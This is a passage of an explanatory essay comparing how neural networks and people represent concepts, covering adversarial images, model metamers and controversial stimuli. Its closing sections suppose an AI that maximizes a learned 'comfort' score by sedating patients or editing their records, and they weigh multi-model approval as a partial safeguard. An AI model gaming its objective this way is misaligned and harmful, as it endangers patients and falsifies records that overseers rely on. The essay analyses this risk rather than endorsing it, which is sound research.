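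Brain studies provide hardly any evidence about moral concepts. One study in López-Cardona and colleagues' review trained language models further, either on moral reasoning or on scans of people making moral judgements. Neither kind of training consistently made the models better at predicting brain responses. The models and people might represent morality differently, but scans are noisy and such datasets are small, so the study might equally have been unable to detect a match.

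## Tests designed to make humans and AI disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) uses an example to explain why agreement on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a network works as people do. Pet owners mostly take pictures with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network trained to tell pets from wild animals could do well by detecting faint traces of the camera. Such a network might even be more accurate than one that relies on the animal.

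To see how much ordinary pictures can hide, suppose that a network gives each picture the score

w × animal + (1 − w) × camera

and answers "pet" if the score is positive. "Animal" is 1 for a pet and −1 for a wild animal, and "camera" is 1 for a phone and −1 for a professional camera.

| Weight on the animal (w) | Pet, phone | Wild, professional | Pet, professional | Wild, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
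| 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The weight doesn't affect the scores for the first two kinds of picture, so the three networks score them identically and agree on both the groups and the distances between such pictures. If these pictures make up 95 percent of a collection, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 that could show that the network with a weight of 0.1 is different. A researcher who deliberately collects professional photographs of pets needs only a handful of pictures to show this.

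The other two networks pass even that test. To distinguish them from a person, who uses only the animal, a tester has to make the camera traces stronger than usual. Given a wild animal photographed on a phone, the network with a weight of 0.6 switches to "pet" once the traces are more than 1.5 times their usual strength, and the network with a weight of 0.9 switches once they are more than 9 times their usual strength. The person's answer never changes as long as the traces stay too faint to see.

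### Changes too small to see

Real classifiers fail in much this way. A classifier may label a picture of an apple correctly, then confidently call it a toaster after changes that people barely notice. Researchers have known about such altered images since 2013, and these images affect large models such as CLIP as well as small ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute the failures to a subtle mismatch between how people recognize objects and what a network learns from labeled pictures. The two agree in most cases, which ordinary tests measure, but finding the cases where they disagree takes a deliberate search.

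Changes to an image that fool one network often fool others too, but they don't fool people as much. So networks share some of the features responsible. But the difference between networks and people may depend on how long people look. Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite an experiment in which altered images somewhat misled people who saw them only very briefly.

The failure also appears late in the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained simple classifiers on a network's intermediate layers and tested them on an altered picture. Most of the classifiers still gave the original answer, and only those on the last few layers gave the new one. Studies that compare every layer and report the best match could therefore find human-like similarities in a network whose final answer is wrong.

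### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

Altered images differ in ways that matter to a network but not to people. Researchers can also look for differences that are enormous to people but make no difference to a network. Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they are physically different but look the same, as some mixtures of light do. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

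The researchers recorded how one stage of a network responded to a natural photograph. They then adjusted random noise until that stage responded to it in nearly the same way. The resulting image is called a metamer of the photograph. Later stages receive only what this stage passes on, so their responses matched too, including the network's final answer. From that stage onwards, the distance between the photograph and its metamer is close to zero.

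People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from the early stages of all ten standard vision networks, but did barely better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The ten included the two networks that ranked highest at the time at predicting brain responses. Metamers for two networks trained to recognize spoken words also became hard for people to recognize. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely less on texture solved the problem.

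Adversarial training helped more. It adds altered pictures to the training data with their original labels, so the network learns to ignore the alterations. Metamers from these networks were easier to recognize, though still harder than natural pictures. Training on random alterations of the same size did not have this benefit. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted altered pictures better did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (correlation of 0.31).

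Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late stages of standard networks, but tended to recognize the ones that people recognized. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by making metamers for several networks at once. Each picture has to match the original in every network, so it can't differ in ways that only one of them ignores. Even metamers from late stages could then look natural and be recognizable.

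The method may make networks seem stranger than they usually are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search to find pictures that a network treats alike. For standard networks, other networks recognized these pictures far more often than they recognized late-stage metamers, even though these pictures differed more from the originals than the metamers did. Feather and colleagues' metamers therefore show that a network treats some unrecognizable pictures as equivalent to a natural one, but not that most equivalent pictures are unrecognizable.

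People might also have blind spots, but nobody can make metamers for one person's brain in this way, because that would require recording the brain's activity in full detail. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design made the networks' blind spots much smaller, so a recognition system need not have such large ones.

### Pictures that make two models disagree

Golan and colleagues search for pictures on which two models disagree, then let people decide between them. For example, to find a picture x that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they look for a high value of

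min[p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)],

where p is the probability that each model gives to its digit. The value is high only if both models are confident. At least one of them must then be wrong about what people see, and both may be. Golan and colleagues call such pictures controversial stimuli.

In their first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and the researchers compared the ratings with the outputs of nine models. Most of the models were discriminative, meaning that they had learned only to tell the digits apart. People often saw no digit in the pictures on which two of these models disagreed. The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative. It had learned what pictures of each digit look like as a whole, and it classified a picture by finding the digit that best accounted for it. But the discriminative models predicted people's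 ratings better on the ordinary digits alone, so a test without controversial pictures would have ranked the wrong models highest.

A second experiment, with 60 people and small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a similar result. The best of seven models combined both kinds of learning. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied the method to similarity. People judged how different pairs of faces looked, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of six networks that had the same design but different training. Controversial pairs identified a best network, while random pairs and pairs chosen to cover a wide range of dissimilarity did not. The best network had learned to work out the settings of the computer model that generated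 each face, which suggests that people's sense of facial similarity partly reflects the causes of an image. The researchers warn that controversial pairs magnify the differences between models, so they are better for ranking models than for measuring how close each one is to people.

The same approach has revealed differences between models of the brain. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to design pictures to control the firing of monkeys' neurons.

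Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed this line of research in August 2026, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026). Kriegeskorte said in an interview about the review, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (Zuckerman Institute), that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", though some are clearly less wrong than others.

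### Seeing at several scales at once

People's eyes move constantly, and only the centre of their vision is sharp, so they see the same object at many levels of blur. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by giving a classifier four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with small random shifts and noise. They also combined the answers from several of its layers. They then changed pictures until the classifier switched to an answer they had chosen.

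The changes made sense to people with this classifier, whereas with an ordinary one they usually look like noise. As a cloud turned into a mountain, a dark outline appeared and the white of the cloud became snow. An elephant turned green and spiky as it became a dinosaur, and a new edge divided a pear into two apples.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that networks trained on pictures from the internet will learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants if they have to work across scales. The result suggests that pictures alone don't determine which concept a network learns. But the classifier also differed from ordinary ones in its noise, its random shifts and the way it combined layers, so scale may not explain the result. And when Fort and Lakshminarayanan searched for changes at several resolutions at once, they got recognizable pictures even from ordinary classifiers.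 So ordinary networks may, like SigLIP, already have much of the human concept, mixed with other features that can outweigh it.

The new classifier was also easier to fool than it first seemed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a public version more rigorously in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Its measured accuracy on altered pictures fell from 62 to 11 percent on a set with ten classes, and from 48 to 14 percent on a set with a hundred. Only some of the small changes that fooled it were meaningful to people. A classifier can therefore respond to human-like features when a picture changes a lot, but still depend on features hidden from people when it changes a little.

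Other constraints might also make networks more human-like. Many networks shrink an image as they process it, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. Feather and colleagues found that filtering out this detail first made metamers from the middle stages much easier to recognize, though not those from the last stages. Having to account for the whole picture, as generative models do, may also help. Smoothness may be a third useful constraint. Mineault describes a 2019 study of mice in which the variance of the nth dimension of brain activity fell roughly as 1/n. The researchers argued that a slower decline would make the brain's responses change too abruptly when an image changed slightly.

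None of these constraints requires human labels. If they turn out to be enough, a machine could acquire a more human-like similarity structure without copying it from us, though it would need both data and constraints like ours.

### How far newer models have closed the gaps

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four classifiers that resist altered images unusually well. They looked for controversial pictures, which make two classifiers give different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". They searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce, so that all of them contained something like an object. The search produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people then chose between the two classifiers' answers.

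On pictures designed to make two of the four classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85 percent of the time. The classifiers' scores look worse than they are, because people could choose only between the two classifiers' answers. Exactly one classifier matched each choice, so the four scores had to average about 50 percent. More important, none of the four did much better than the others. In simulations, a classifier that drew the line between categories where people do scored about 86 percent.

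For a fairer measure, the researchers tested 17 other robust classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while pairs of people agreed 81.3 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Pairs of these classifiers agreed only 67.2 percent of the time, so they had not converged on a shared but inhuman way of classifying the pictures. Classifiers that were more resistant to altered images did not agree more with people.

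All 21 were specialized image classifiers, and Reznik and colleagues chose the 17 from a ranking as it stood in February 2025. General-purpose models may do better, but they still have the older problem with altered images. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that models without robust training scored close to zero on such images. Large-scale adversarial training on images and text together did the most to make them robust. Randomly transforming each picture before the model processed it also helped a great deal. But Zhang and colleagues found that randomness had made the multi-resolution classifier look more robust than it was, so random transformation needs equally rigorous tests.

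### Defects, or a narrow shared structure?

On an optimistic reading, these gaps are defects that better training will remove. Several changes have already made networks more human-like. Blind spots also differ from network to network, as we would expect if they were accidents of training. Pictures that have to satisfy several networks at once are easier for people to recognize.

On a pessimistic reading, humans and AI share only a narrow structure, which looks broad because ordinary pictures rarely test anything outside it. Each remedy works mainly on the problem it was designed for. For example, adversarial training makes networks resist small changes to a picture, but the classifiers that resisted them best still disagreed with people about controversial pictures. Mineault's view that there is a small shared core alongside many features specific to each model fits this reading.

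The evidence supports the pessimistic reading of current image classifiers better than it supports a permanent limit. Whether a remedy also supports an *objective* similarity structure depends on how it works. Adversarial training trains a network to ignore changes that researchers chose because people ignore them. If it succeeds, the network has learned a human standard, as the AligNet models did. It would be more informative if a constraint that makes no reference to people closed gaps its designers had not planned for, on both metamers and controversial pictures.

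### Optimizing for a learned concept

The gaps matter much more when a system searches for whatever best fits a concept than when it only classifies what it is given. Suppose that an AI system has to keep patients comfortable, and that in its training examples comfortable patients also had calm entries in their records. It learns the score

0.9 × comfort + 0.1 × calm records.

This is nearly perfect on ordinary cases. But suppose one unit of effort can raise comfort by 1 or the calmness of the records by 20, for instance by sedating patients or editing their notes. The first raises the score by 0.9 and the second by 2, so a system that maximizes the score will put all its effort into the records. They are the wrong feature and have only a small weight, but they are much easier to change. Altered images exploit the same weakness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan relate this weakness to Goodhart's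 law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

A more powerful search makes the problem worse. Suppose a system agrees with people on 99.9999 percent of actions, but the remaining one in a million is harmful and scores higher than any good action. If the system compares a hundred actions, it has about one chance in ten thousand of finding a harmful one. If it compares a billion, it will find about a thousand and choose one of them.

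If the gaps are defects, developers could remove them before a system relies on its concept of "good", though they would have to find errors in cases that nobody has thought of. If the shared structure is narrow, the search may just find another error after each correction. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that further reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for its results) is then more dangerous, and there is less reason to hand decisions over to AI. But if AI systems have found a natural concept of good, not handing decisions over is also risky, because people might redirect the systems towards narrower goals.

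A developer could gain some protection by requiring several separately trained models to approve an action, since an action that exploits a quirk of one model would often fail with another. The protection is partial because altered images often fool several networks, and models that learned from the same human judgements may share mistakes. A developer could also restrict the system to actions similar to ones people have already judged, but the system would then miss good actions that nobody has considered.

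Controversial cases, on which two models disagree, could help researchers find the models' errors. Kriegeskorte notes that the method is not limited to images. Researchers could take two language models that agree about everyday moral questions, search for short stories that the models judge in opposite ways, and ask people to judge those stories. If people disagreed about a story, the researchers could not say which model was wrong. A sufficiently powerful search might also find stories that mislead people.
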